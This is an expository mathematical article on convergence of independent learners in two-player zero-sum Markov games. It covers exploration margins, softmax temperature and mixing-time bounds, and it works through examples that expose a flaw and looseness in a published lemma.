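# Convergence of independent learners in two-player Markov games: the role of exploration margins and mixing times

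## Two learners in one Markov game: the basic concepts

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a model of repeated interaction in which the players' joint actions determine both the immediate payoffs and the next situation, or state. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model. It reduces to a repeated matrix game when there is only one state, and to a Markov decision process when there is only one player. Markov decision processes are the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Board games, robot arms that share a task and cars in traffic all fit the Markov game model to some degree.

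Suppose two agents with opposed interests play such a game, each adjusting its behaviour using only its own payoffs and without communicating with the other. Whether their policies approach an equilibrium, and in how many steps, depends largely on exploration, because their policies also determine which states and actions they gather data about. Two measures of exploration are the smallest probability that any action receives and the time it takes for the influence of the starting state to fade.

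### The game and its value

The game has a finite set of states $\mathcal S$. In state $s$, player 1 picks an action $a$ and player 2 simultaneously picks an action $b$, each from a finite set. Player 1 receives $r(s,a,b)$ and player 2 receives $-r(s,a,b)$, so the game is zero-sum. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$. Both players multiply a payoff $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The article *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics covers both infinite games and Shapley's games, which end with positive probability at every step. A game that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step has the same expected total payoff as a discounted game that never stops.

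A player could in principle let its choice depend on the whole history of play. A stationary policy is much simpler: a rule $\pi^1(a\mid s)$ that gives a probability to each action in each state, the same at all times. Shapley proved that a discounted zero-sum game always has an equilibrium in stationary policies, a result that Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, trace through its later extension to games with many players and unrelated payoffs. For a pair $\pi=(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ the value function is player 1's expected discounted payoff from each start,

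$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k,b_k)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

A discounted Markov game has an equilibrium whether or not play keeps circulating through the states. When players care about their long-run average payoff, the classical existence theorems for stationary optimal strategies do assume such circulation. In the discounted case, conditions on state visits are introduced only because the players have to find the equilibrium from data.

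A simple example is a game with two states, Play and Rest. In Play, each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 receives 1 if the sides match and 0 if they differ. In Rest, the players still choose sides, but the payoff is always 0. The game alternates between the two states whatever the players choose. At equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2 in Play, so player 1 receives 1/2 on average per visit. With $\gamma=0.9$, player 1's value from Play is $0.5/(1-0.81)\approx 2.63$, and the value from Rest is 0.9 times that, about 2.37.

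### The Nash gap

The Nash gap measures the distance from equilibrium by asking how much each player could gain by changing its policy while the other stays put. From a start $s$ the two gains add up to

$$g_\pi(s)=\max_{\hat\pi^1}V^{\hat\pi^1,\pi^2}(s)-\min_{\hat\pi^2}V^{\pi^1,\hat\pi^2}(s),$$

which is never negative, and is zero in every state exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Researchers turn this into a single number in two ways. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, takes the maximum over start states and calls the result the duality gap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, average over a fixed distribution of starts.

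Suppose player 1 shows heads 60% of the time and player 2 shows heads 50% of the time in the coin game. Player 1 cannot gain by changing strategy. Player 2 could cut player 1's payoff at each visit to Play from 0.5 to 0.4 by always showing tails. The gap is then about 0.53 starting from Play and 0.47 starting from Rest, so its maximum over the two states is 0.53 and its equally weighted average is 0.50.

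The difference between the averaged gap and the maximum gap can grow with the number of states. Against a fixed opponent, a player has one policy that is best from every starting state, so the averaged gap is the average of the per-state gaps and never exceeds the maximum. If every state has weight at least $w$ in the average, the maximum is at most $1/w$ times the average. With a hundred equally weighted states, an averaged gap of 0.01 is compatible with a gap of 1 in one of them. If the start distribution leaves out a state, no such bound on the maximum holds.

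### Shapley's minimax iteration

Someone who knows the whole game can solve it by a method that Shapley gave. For a payoff matrix $M$, let $\mathrm{val}(M)=\max_x\min_y x^\top M y$ be the amount that player 1 can guarantee with a randomised choice of row. The minimax Bellman operator $\mathcal B$ takes a guess $v$ of the value of each state and returns a new one:

$$(\mathcal B v)(s)=\mathrm{val}\Big[r(s,\cdot,\cdot)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\cdot,\cdot)\,v(s')\Big].$$

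This means adding $v$, the assumed value of the future, to the immediate payoffs and solving the resulting matrix game in each state.

Repeating this works because $\mathcal B$ is a $\gamma$-contraction. Suppose that two guesses $v$ and $v'$ differ by at most $c$ in every state. The expected future payoff is a weighted average of the guesses, so after discounting, the entries of the two matrices differ by at most $\gamma c$. The payoff of every pair of randomised choices then also differs by at most $\gamma c$, and therefore so does the amount that player 1 can guarantee. This gives

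$$\|\mathcal B v-\mathcal B v'\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-v'\|_\infty .$$

The operator therefore has exactly one fixed point $v_*$, the equilibrium value, and each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. In the coin game, starting from zero, the estimates for (Play, Rest) are (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.45), and the largest error falls from 2.63 to 2.37 to 2.13. Solving the matrix game built from $v_*$ in each state yields equilibrium policies. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that this iteration has no counterpart for games that are not zero-sum, because a general matrix game can have several equilibria with different payoffs and so has no single value to use in the update.

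An independent learner cannot run the iteration directly, since it knows neither $r$ nor $P$ and never sees a full payoff matrix. It can try to imitate the iteration by learning to play the local matrix game in each state while estimating the value of future play. Zhang proves that the Nash gap is small when the policies nearly solve the local games and the value estimates nearly satisfy $v=\mathcal B v$. The two tasks interfere with each other, because changing the value estimates changes the local games, and changing the policies changes the data used to estimate the values.

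### A moving environment and narrow feedback

From player 1's side, the opponent is part of the environment. Averaging over the opponent's choices gives the payoff and the transition probabilities that player 1 actually faces,

$$\bar r(s,a)=\sum_b\pi^2(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b),\qquad \bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b\pi^2(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

If $\pi^2$ stays fixed, player 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of every action in every state, converges with probability one as long as every state-action pair keeps recurring and the step sizes shrink suitably. If player 2 is also learning, $\bar r$ and $\bar P$ change over time. In the coin game, heads is the better choice for player 1 while player 2 shows heads 70% of the time, but tails is better once player 2 has moved to 30%, so data from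 the first period would then lead player 1 to the wrong choice.

In a Markov game, unlike a repeated matrix game, each player keeps its own estimate of the value of each state, and the two estimates $v^1$ and $v^2$ need not sum to zero during learning. The local games that the learners face may therefore not be exactly zero-sum, even though the true game is. Ozdaglar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both treat this as a main obstacle in their proofs. The difficulty is real because even fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past action frequencies, fails to converge in some general matrix games.

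How hard the problem is also depends on what each player observes. Ozdaglar and colleagues separate three settings. In the easiest, the players know the payoffs and transition probabilities and see each other's actions. In a harder one, they must learn the payoffs and transitions but still see each other's actions. In the minimal-information setting, a player sees only the state, its own action and its own payoff, and may not know that an opponent exists. This last kind of observation is usually called payoff-based feedback or bandit feedback.

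Learning is independent, or uncoupled, when each player updates from its own observations, without communication or shared randomness. Some methods converge only if one player updates much more slowly than the other. Chen and colleagues do not count these methods as independent, because the players must implicitly coordinate on which one updates slowly.

The data also come from a single trajectory. Each step begins in the state where the last one ended, with no resets and no simulator that would let a player sample a state at will. A player who lacks data on a state may be unable to reach it alone, because the transitions may also depend on the opponent's actions.

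### Convergence of the policies in play, and rationality

Many guarantees in this field concern averages of past policies. A classical result for zero-sum matrix games is that if both players use a no-regret method, meaning one that does on average about as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, then their time-averaged strategies approach equilibrium, although the strategies they play in each round may not converge.

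In the coin-matching game, taken on its own as a matrix game, the players' average play can be an equilibrium even when their play in each round is far from one. This happens when they take turns switching to a best response. From heads-heads, player 2 moves to tails, player 1 follows to tails, player 2 goes back to heads, and player 1 follows again, which restarts the cycle. Over a full cycle each player shows heads exactly half the time, so the averages form an equilibrium with a Nash gap of 0. In every round, however, both players' choices are fully predictable, and the gap is 1, the largest possible value.

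Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the current policies approach equilibrium. Regret bounds do not in general imply it, as *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) notes. It matters whenever the agents are actually playing, since their rewards depend on their current policies. It can also be faster than average-iterate convergence. According to *The Harder Path* (2026), this is the case for a form of mirror descent that receives exact feedback on all its actions. Last-iterate results are much scarcer for learners with noisy, payoff-based feedback, which cannot average away the fluctuations in their own policies.

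A self-interested agent needs a learning method that does more than converge when both players use it. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, also asked for rationality, meaning that if the opponent settles on a stationary policy, the learner should reach a best response to it. Chen and colleagues note that Shapley's iteration is not rational in this sense because its output does not depend on the opponent. Against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time in Play, the equilibrium policy keeps earning 0.5 per visit, while a best response earns 0.7.

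Bowling and Veloso found that existing algorithms failed to be both rational and convergent. They proposed one that learns quickly while losing and slowly while winning, proved that it is rational, and showed its convergence only in experiments. Later work proves both properties, though the definition of rationality varies slightly. Zhang requires only that the opponent's policy converge, whereas Chen and colleagues assume that it is fixed from the start, because otherwise their bound would depend on how quickly it converges.

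### The chain that two policies induce

When both players hold their policies fixed, the states form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its transition probabilities are

$$P_\pi(s,s')=\sum_{a,b}\pi^1(a\mid s)\,\pi^2(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The chain is irreducible if every state can be reached from every other. It is aperiodic if the numbers of steps in which it can return to a state have no common divisor greater than 1. An irreducible chain has exactly one stationary distribution $\mu_\pi$, a distribution over states that one more step leaves unchanged. The entry $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the long-run share of time the chain spends in $s$, and it equals one divided by the average time between visits. The smallest entry, $\mu_{\min}$, is the share of time spent in the least-visited state.

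If the chain is also aperiodic, the distribution over states approaches $\mu_\pi$ from every start, at a geometric rate. The mixing time puts a number on this. For an accuracy $\eta>0$,

$$t_{\pi,\eta}=\min\Big\{k\ge 0:\ \max_{s}\big\|P_\pi^k(s,\cdot)-\mu_\pi\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\eta\Big\},$$

where the total variation distance $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Because the approach is geometric, the mixing time grows only like $\log(1/\eta)$ as the accuracy tightens.

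The hitting time is the expected number of steps until the chain first reaches a target state from a given start. Zhang assumes that a single finite number $L$, the uniform hitting time, bounds this expectation for every start, target and pair of stationary policies.

The coin game switches state at every step under any policies, so the hitting time from one state to the other is 1, and $L=1$. Yet the chain never mixes. It is in its starting state after an even number of steps and in the other state after an odd number, so its total variation distance from the stationary distribution (1/2, 1/2) stays at 1/2. More generally, if a two-state chain moves from A to B with probability $p$ and from B to A with probability $q$, the hitting times are $1/p$ and $1/q$, and each step multiplies the distance from stationarity by $|1-p-q|$.

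| $p$ (A to B) | $q$ (B to A) | Longest hitting time | $\mu_{\min}$ | Mixing time ($\eta=1/4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | never mixes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 35 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

The chain with $p=0.001$ mixes in one step but spends about 999 of every 1,000 steps in state A, so a learner who needs data on B waits a long time. A short mixing time helps a learner only if $\mu_{\min}$ is not tiny. The always-switching chain never mixes, but the learner still gets regular data on both states because the chain visits each one every other step. Aperiodicity matters mostly for proofs in which one waits for a mixing time and then treats the current state as a draw from the stationary distribution.

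Assumptions about hitting and assumptions about mixing therefore cover different games. Chen and colleagues assume that at least one pair of policies induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. The coin game has no such pair, although its hitting time is as short as possible. In a variant where the game leaves Play exactly when player 1 shows heads, the chain is irreducible and aperiodic if player 1 randomises, so the assumption holds. But if player 1 always shows tails, play never reaches Rest, and no finite $L$ exists.

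### Why an untried action blocks learning

A payoff-based learner updates only its estimate for the state and action that just occurred. Chen and colleagues point out that under a deterministic policy, only one entry per state in the table of estimates ever changes, so the table as a whole cannot converge to the right values. If player 1 always shows heads in Play, its estimate for tails keeps its initial value, whatever payoff tails would now give. An unvisited state is worse because the learner gets no data on any action there, and the value estimates of the states that lead to it also lack data.

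Ozdaglar and colleagues assume for their basic result that play visits each state infinitely often, and they list conditions on the game that guarantee it. A strong condition is that play can reach any state from any other whatever actions the players take. A much weaker one is that, for each pair of states, some sequence of joint actions leads from the first to the second. The weaker condition is enough if both players also randomise, because they will then eventually play every useful sequence of actions.

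Even a pair $(s,a)$ that is sure to occur sooner or later may occur rarely. In the long run it occurs in a fraction $\mu_\pi(s)\,\pi^1(a\mid s)$ of all steps. In the last chain of the table, an action that player 1 takes in state B with probability 0.01 comes up about once in 100,000 steps. A learner can compensate by dividing each update by the probability of the action just taken, which keeps the average update the same for every action. But each occurrence of an action with probability 0.01 then moves its estimate a hundred times as far, which also increases the noise. Finite-time results therefore need a lower bound on the action probabilities. This bound is the margin, $\delta$, and the pairs of policies that satisfy it form the soft policy class $\Pi_\delta$.

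### Softmax and the temperature

The simplest way to secure a margin is to play the apparently best action most of the time and a uniformly random one with a small fixed probability. A smoother and more common device is the softmax function. Given estimates $q(a)$ of what each action is worth in the current state, it assigns the probabilities

$$\sigma_\tau(q)(a)=\frac{\exp(q(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(q(a')/\tau)},$$

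where $\tau>0$ is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability almost evenly, and as $\tau$ falls towards zero the choice approaches a plain best response. Softmax is also the exact solution of a modified problem: it maximises the expected estimate plus $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, entropy being a measure of randomness that runs from 0 for a certain choice to $\log A$ for an even spread over $A$ actions.

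That fact bounds the loss from smoothing. The best action has entropy 0 and scores $\max_a q(a)$ on the modified problem, so the softmax policy scores at least as much. Its entropy bonus is at most $\tau\log A$, so its expected estimate is within $\tau\log A$ of the maximum. When both players smooth at a fixed temperature, the natural resting point is a pair of policies that are softmax responses to each other, known as a Nash distribution or quantal response equilibrium. In a matrix game its Nash gap is at most $\tau$ times the sum of the logarithms of the two players' action counts. The error is larger in a Markov game because it accumulates over discounted future steps.

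A lower temperature reduces this bias but makes the learner try actions with lower estimates much less often. With two actions whose estimates are 1 and 0, the inferior one has probability 0.27 at $\tau=1$, about 0.007 at $\tau=0.2$, 0.000045 at $\tau=0.1$ and two in a billion at $\tau=0.05$. Halving a low temperature halves the bound on the bias but roughly squares the smallest probability. If the estimates span a range $R$, every action has probability at least $e^{-R/\tau}/A$, and this exponentially small margin enters the bound on the mixing time.

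## How a minimum action probability bounds the mixing time

A lemma in the preprint version of the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues uses a margin to derive a single bound on the mixing time for all pairs of policies that respect that margin. A single bound is necessary because the learners keep changing their policies, and a mixing time computed for one pair may not hold for the next.

### The statement

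The lemma requires that at least one pair of policies induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Chen and colleagues call this pair, $\pi_b$, the benchmark exploration policy. The proof uses it only for comparison, and the players need not play it or know it. Let $P_b$ be its transition matrix, $\mu_b$ its stationary distribution and $\mu_{b,\min}$ the smallest entry of $\mu_b$. Let $r_b$ be the smallest $k$ for which all entries of $P_b^k$ are positive, meaning that the chain can reach any state from any other in exactly $k$ steps. Such a $k$ exists because the chain is irreducible and aperiodic and has finitely many states.

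The two players may have different margins, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and the soft policy class $\Pi_\delta$ contains the policy pairs that satisfy both. The lemma has four parts.

1. Every pair $\pi$ in $\Pi_\delta$ induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain, which therefore has a unique stationary distribution $\mu_\pi$.
2. All these chains approach their stationary distributions at a common geometric rate $\rho_\delta<1$, with $\|P_\pi^k(s,\cdot)-\mu_\pi\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le 2\rho_\delta^k$ from every start $s$. If the benchmark chain takes $t_{\pi_b,\eta}$ steps to reach accuracy $\eta$, the number of steps that the slowest chain in the class takes is at most
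$$\frac{t_{\pi_b,\eta}}{(\delta_1\delta_2)^{r_b}\,\mu_{b,\min}} .$$
3. The stationary distribution is a Lipschitz function of the policies: a change of size $x$ in the policies moves it by at most $\hat L_\delta\,x$, where $\hat L_\delta=2\log(8|\mathcal S|/\rho_\delta)/\log(1/\rho_\delta)$.
4. The smallest entry of $\mu_\pi$ has a positive lower bound that holds for every pair in the class.

The whole class therefore mixes fast if the margins are large, $r_b$ is small, and the benchmark chain mixes fast and visits the states fairly evenly.

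Most authors assume much more than one good pair. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly all finite-sample results for learners with changing policies assume a common mixing rate for all policies, or at least for all policies that the algorithm produces. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026), which concerns a single agent that learns a policy and a value estimate together, objects to the second version because verifying it would require controlling the same sequence of policies whose convergence one is trying to prove.

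The existence of a benchmark, by contrast, is a property of the game. Anyone who knows which transitions are possible can test for it by checking whether uniformly random play induces an irreducible and aperiodic chain. If some benchmark exists, uniform play also induces such a chain, because it gives every action a positive probability and so falls under the first part of the lemma. The 2026 paper requires only irreducibility and handles periodic chains with a "lazy" version, which sometimes stays in its current state. The coin game, whose chain never mixes, would meet that weaker condition.

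### The proof, step by step

**Every pair contains a share of the benchmark.** In state $s$, a pair in $\Pi_\delta$ plays any given joint action $(a,b)$ with probability $\pi^1(a\mid s)\,\pi^2(b\mid s)>\delta_1\delta_2$. The benchmark plays it with probability at most 1. Therefore

$$\pi^1(a\mid s)\,\pi^2(b\mid s)\;\ge\;\delta_1\delta_2\;\pi_b(a,b\mid s).$$

This means that $\pi$ is a mixture, $\pi=\delta_1\delta_2\,\pi_b+(1-\delta_1\delta_2)\,\tilde\pi$, where $\tilde\pi$ is the remainder. Play under $\pi$ looks as if the players tossed a shared biased coin at each step, and both followed the benchmark with probability $\delta_1\delta_2$ and $\tilde\pi$ otherwise. The players do not share a coin, and $\tilde\pi$ may correlate their actions in a way that independent players could not, but the chain's transitions depend only on the overall mixture.

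**The share survives over several steps.** Averaging the transition probabilities over actions gives $P_\pi(s,s')\ge\delta_1\delta_2\,P_b(s,s')$ for every pair of states. Matrices with non-negative entries preserve such inequalities when one multiplies them, so

$$P_\pi^{r}(s,s')\;\ge\;(\delta_1\delta_2)^{r}\,P_b^{r}(s,s').$$

The coin has to select the benchmark $r$ times in a row. At $r=r_b$ every entry on the right-hand side is positive, so under $\pi$ the chain can also go from any state to any state in $r_b$ steps. The same holds for $r_b+1$ steps, and since consecutive numbers have no common divisor above 1, the chain is aperiodic. This proves the first part of the lemma.

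**The start stops mattering.** Since all entries of $P_b^{r_b}$ are positive, some constant $\kappa>0$ satisfies $P_b^{r_b}(s,s')\ge\kappa\,\mu_b(s')$ for all $s$ and $s'$. Combining the two inequalities,

$$P_\pi^{r_b}(s,s')\;\ge\;\theta\,\mu_b(s'),\qquad \theta=\kappa\,(\delta_1\delta_2)^{r_b}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $s$, so a fraction $\theta$ of the chain's distribution after $r_b$ steps is the same for every starting state.

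Now run two copies of the chain from different starts. After each block of $r_b$ steps, both copies draw their state from $\mu_b$ with probability at least $\theta$, and one can let them share the draw. Once they are in the same state, one can let them move together for good. The chance that they are still apart after $m$ blocks is therefore at most $(1-\theta)^m$, and the total variation distance between their distributions cannot exceed that chance. If the second copy starts from $\mu_\pi$, its distribution never changes, so

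$$\|P_\pi^k(s,\cdot)-\mu_\pi\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\;\le\;(1-\theta)^{\lfloor k/r_b\rfloor}.$$

Around $r_b\log(1/\eta)/\theta$ steps are enough to bring the distance below $\eta$. The margins enter only through $\theta$, which shrinks like $(\delta_1\delta_2)^{r_b}$.

Probabilists call an inequality of the form $P(s,\cdot)\ge\theta\nu$ a minorisation. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) uses a stronger condition, in which the inequality holds for every action in every state. Every policy then satisfies it in a single step, so no exploration margin is necessary. The lemma is for games where only the benchmark guarantees overlap, and perhaps only after several steps.

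Chen and colleagues follow a textbook proof that compares $P_\pi^{r_b}$ with $\mu_\pi$ instead of $\mu_b$. They therefore have to bound the ratio $\mu_b(s')/\mu_\pi(s')$ from below, which introduces the factor $\mu_{b,\min}$ into their formula. The argument with two copies doesn't need this factor.

Another block of steps leaves $\mu_\pi$ unchanged, so averaging the minorisation over $\mu_\pi$ gives $\mu_\pi(s')\ge\theta\,\mu_b(s')$. The long-run fraction of time spent in each state is therefore at least $\kappa(\delta_1\delta_2)^{r_b}\mu_{b,\min}$. This bound is an explicit form of the fourth part and has the same exponent as the mixing bound.

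**Lipschitz dependence.** For two pairs $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the class, the stationary distributions differ by

$$\mu_{\pi'}-\mu_\pi=\sum_{k\ge 0}\mu_{\pi'}\,(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi)\,P_\pi^{k}.$$

The factor $P_{\pi'}-P_\pi$ is the disturbance from playing $\pi'$ instead of $\pi$ for one step, and multiplying by $P_\pi^k$ gives what is left of it $k$ steps later. What is left shrinks geometrically, so the sum is roughly the size of one disturbance times the mixing time. The constant in the lemma, $\hat L_\delta=2+2\log(8|\mathcal S|)/\log(1/\rho_\delta)$, has this form. The stationary distribution of a slowly mixing chain is therefore very sensitive to small changes in the policies. This affects any learner whose convergence proof, like that of Chen and colleagues, relies on the stationary distribution drifting slowly while the policies change.

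### Earlier versions of the lemma

Chen and colleagues present the lemma as an extension of Lemma 4 in "Zhang et al. (2022c)", and credit that work with everything except the explicit mixing bound. In the preprint's reference list, that label refers to Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022), *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which studies many agents cooperating over a network. But the published version of the paper describes the same reference as a study of off-policy actor-critic learning, in which one policy collects the data and the agent improves another. That description fits the neighbouring entry in the preprint's list, *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) by Zhang, Tachet and Laroche, which studies a single agent. The labels were probably mixed up, and the lemma more likely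 extends the single-agent paper.

That paper proves a common mixing rate by compactness. Whether a finite chain is irreducible and aperiodic depends only on which transitions have positive probability, and a finite state space allows only finitely many such patterns. So there is a single number of steps $t$ after which all entries of $P^t$ are positive for every chain in the class. If the class is closed and bounded, the smallest entry of $P^t$ attains its minimum over the class, so that minimum is also positive. This proves that a common rate exists but gives no formula for it.

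*Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (2023) has a parallel result for Markov potential games, in which one common function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. It shows that all policies that mix in a fixed amount of random exploration share a convergence rate and a lower bound on visits. However, its constants are suprema over this class of policies, so they also leave the effect of the exploration level implicit.

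*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) comes closer to the proof above. It runs two copies of a single-agent chain until they meet, and it covers all policies whose action probabilities stay within a bounded ratio of those of a reference policy. In the game, that ratio is at most $1/(\delta_1\delta_2)$. Chen and colleagues contributed an explicit bound in terms of this ratio, which shows how the bound weakens as the margin shrinks.

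### Two states that change only by agreement

In a game with two states, A and B, each player chooses "stay" or "switch", and the state changes only if both choose "switch". If each player's probability of choosing "switch" is the same in both states, the state changes with the same probability $p$ at every step. The stationary distribution is then (1/2, 1/2), and the state distribution's distance from it after $k$ steps is $\tfrac12|1-2p|^k$.

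With margins $\delta_1=\delta_2=0.1$, the slowest pair chooses "switch" as rarely as the class allows. The state then changes with probability $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ per step, and the distance after $k$ steps is $\tfrac12\times0.98^k$, which falls to 1/4 after 35 steps. With margins of 0.01, the state changes on average once in 10,000 steps, and the distance takes 3,466 steps to fall to 1/4. The customary threshold is 1/4 because reaching a finer accuracy $\eta$ takes at most about $\log_2(1/\eta)$ times as long.

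We apply the lemma with uniform play as the benchmark, under which the state changes with probability 1/4. The chain can reach both states from either one in one step, so $r_b=1$. The benchmark comes within 1/4 of its stationary distribution after one step, and $\mu_{b,\min}=1/2$. The formula gives $1/(0.01\times0.5)=200$ steps for the larger margin and 20,000 for the smaller.

| Steps to reach accuracy 1/4 | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.01$ |
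|---|---|---|
| Slowest pair that plays the same way in both states | 35 | 3,466 |
| Slowest pair in the whole class | 36 | 3,549 |
| The lemma's formula | 200 | 20,000 |
| The argument with two copies | 277 | 27,726 |
| The last bound that Chen and colleagues' proof supports | 832 | 83,178 |

The slowest pair overall is slightly slower because it can make one state a little easier to leave than the other, which puts the stationary distribution further from one of the starting states. All the bounds are too high, by factors of about 6 to 23, but they scale correctly with the margin. Dividing both margins by 10 multiplies the values in every row by about 100.

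The game also shows how a small margin makes the stationary distribution sensitive to policy changes. If both players choose "switch" half the time and player 1 raises that probability by 0.1 in state A only, the long-run share of B rises from 50% to about 55%. If both players choose "switch" only 10% of the time, the same change raises the share of B from 50% to 67%.

The last row of the table differs from the lemma's formula because the final step of the published proof runs the wrong way. The proof shows that the chains have mixed after

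$$\frac{1}{(\delta_1\delta_2)^{r_b}\mu_{b,\min}}\cdot\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{\log(1/\rho_b)}$$

steps, where $\rho_b$ is the benchmark's geometric rate. Chen and colleagues then put the benchmark's actual mixing time $t_{\pi_b,\eta}$ in place of the second fraction. But the actual mixing time can be much shorter than that fraction, so the result no longer follows.

The lemma can be false for small $\eta$. Suppose each benchmark player chooses "switch" with probability $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. The state then changes with probability 1/2, so the benchmark reaches its stationary distribution exactly after one step. With margins of 0.1, the formula gives 200 steps for every accuracy, but the slowest pair takes at least 308 steps at $\eta=0.001$. The expression above repairs the lemma with a larger constant. The error does not seem to affect the paper's convergence results, which use only the fact that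 the mixing time grows like $\log(1/\eta)$.

### The growth is unavoidable

One might hope that a better proof would remove the dependence on the margin. Chen and colleagues rule this out with a small example that has only one decision-maker. Again there are two states. Action 1 leaves the state as it is and action 2 always changes it. A policy that takes action 1 with probability $\alpha$ in both states, where $\alpha$ lies between 1/2 and 1, induces the matrix

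$$P_\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&1-\alpha\\1-\alpha&\alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the chain starts in the first state, its probability of being there after $k$ steps is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2\alpha-1)^k$. Its distance from the uniform stationary distribution is therefore $\tfrac12(2\alpha-1)^k$, which takes about $\log(1/(2\eta))/\log(1/(2\alpha-1))$ steps to fall to $\eta$. The number of steps goes to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For $\eta=1/4$, it is 4 when $\alpha=0.9$, 35 when $\alpha=0.99$ and 347 when $\alpha=0.999$.

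These chains are all irreducible and aperiodic, and each spends half its time in each state, but their mixing time grows without limit as the margin shrinks. Any bound that holds for the whole class and assumes nothing beyond one good benchmark must therefore also grow without limit.

In this example the mixing time grows like one over the margin. When both players have to choose "switch", it grows like one over the product of the margins, so two players with margins of 0.1 take as long as one player with a margin of 0.01. Neither player can fix this alone, because if player 1 raises its probability of "switch" from 0.1 to 0.9 while player 2 stays at 0.1, the state still changes only 9% of the time.

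### A corridor that mixes fast and hides a state

A second game shows that the mixing time can differ from the time a learner needs to see every state. It has four states in a row. In each of the first three, both players choose "go" or "stop". If both choose "go", play advances one state, and otherwise it returns to the first. From the last state, play returns to the first whatever the players do.

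Let every "go" have probability 0.1, so that an advance succeeds with probability $p=0.01$. Write $T_j$ for the average number of steps until play first reaches state $j$ from the start. Each attempt to get from state $j$ to state $j+1$ costs $T_j+1$ steps, including the steps it takes to get back to $j$, and on average it takes $1/p=100$ attempts. Hence $T_{j+1}=100\,(T_j+1)$. Starting from $T_1=0$, this gives

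$$T_2=100,\qquad T_3=10{,}100,\qquad T_4=1{,}010{,}100 .$$

The last state is more than a million steps away on average, and in the long run play is there once in 1,010,101 steps.

The chain nevertheless mixes almost at once. Its stationary distribution puts 99% of the weight on the first state. From any start, the chain is in that state after one step with probability at least 0.99, so its distribution is already within 0.01 of the stationary one.

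The last state barely affects this distance, because total variation is the largest error in the probability of any event. If the chain spends a millionth of its time in a state in the long run but has not reached it yet, that state adds at most a millionth to the error. But a learner must estimate what happens in that state as accurately as anywhere else if the state affects the Nash gap.

Even the third state is slow to learn about, because player 1 chooses "go" there only about once in 101,000 steps. Player 2 also chooses "go" in only one in ten of those attempts, so play usually returns to the start and player 1 cannot tell why.

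A single agent that chose "go" with probability 0.1 would reach the end of the same corridor after $10+100+1{,}000=1{,}110$ steps on average, while two players who each choose it with probability 0.1 need about a million. If one of the two players raises this probability to 0.9, the average falls to about 1,500 steps. If both do, it falls to under 5.

The corridor also shows how loose the lemma can be. With uniform play as the benchmark, $r_b$ is 4, because play needs exactly four steps to get from the last state back to the last state. The smallest stationary share is 1/85, and the benchmark reaches accuracy 1/4 in one step. With margins of 0.1 the formula gives

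$$\frac{1}{(0.01)^4\times\frac{1}{85}}=8.5\ \text{billion steps}.$$

But every pair in the class fails to advance with probability at least $1-0.9^2=0.19$, and each failure sends play to the first state. The minorisation therefore holds after one step, with $\theta=0.19$, and every pair mixes within 7 steps. The formula is off by a factor of about a billion because the proof uses enough steps that the benchmark chain could be in any state, while mixing only requires that chains from different starts can meet in some state.

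However, no bound with a fixed exponent could cover every game. Two such corridors can be joined so that the third joint "go" in a row takes play from the home state of one to the home state of the other, while any failure returns play to the home state it last left. Crossing over takes 1,010,100 steps on average when each player chooses "go" with probability 0.1. Play spends nearly half its time at each home state, so the starting side matters for a long time, and the mixing time at accuracy 1/4 is about 350,000 steps. The mixing time here grows like $(\delta_1\delta_2)^{-3}$, with one power for each joint move in the crossing, so longer corridors need larger exponents. The lemma's exponent of 5 is still too pessimistic for this game.

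| Game, with every "switch" or "go" at probability 0.1 | Mixing time (accuracy 1/4) | Smallest long-run share of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Two states that change by agreement | 35 | 1/2 |
| Corridor | 1 | about 1 in a million |
| Two corridors joined | about 350,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |

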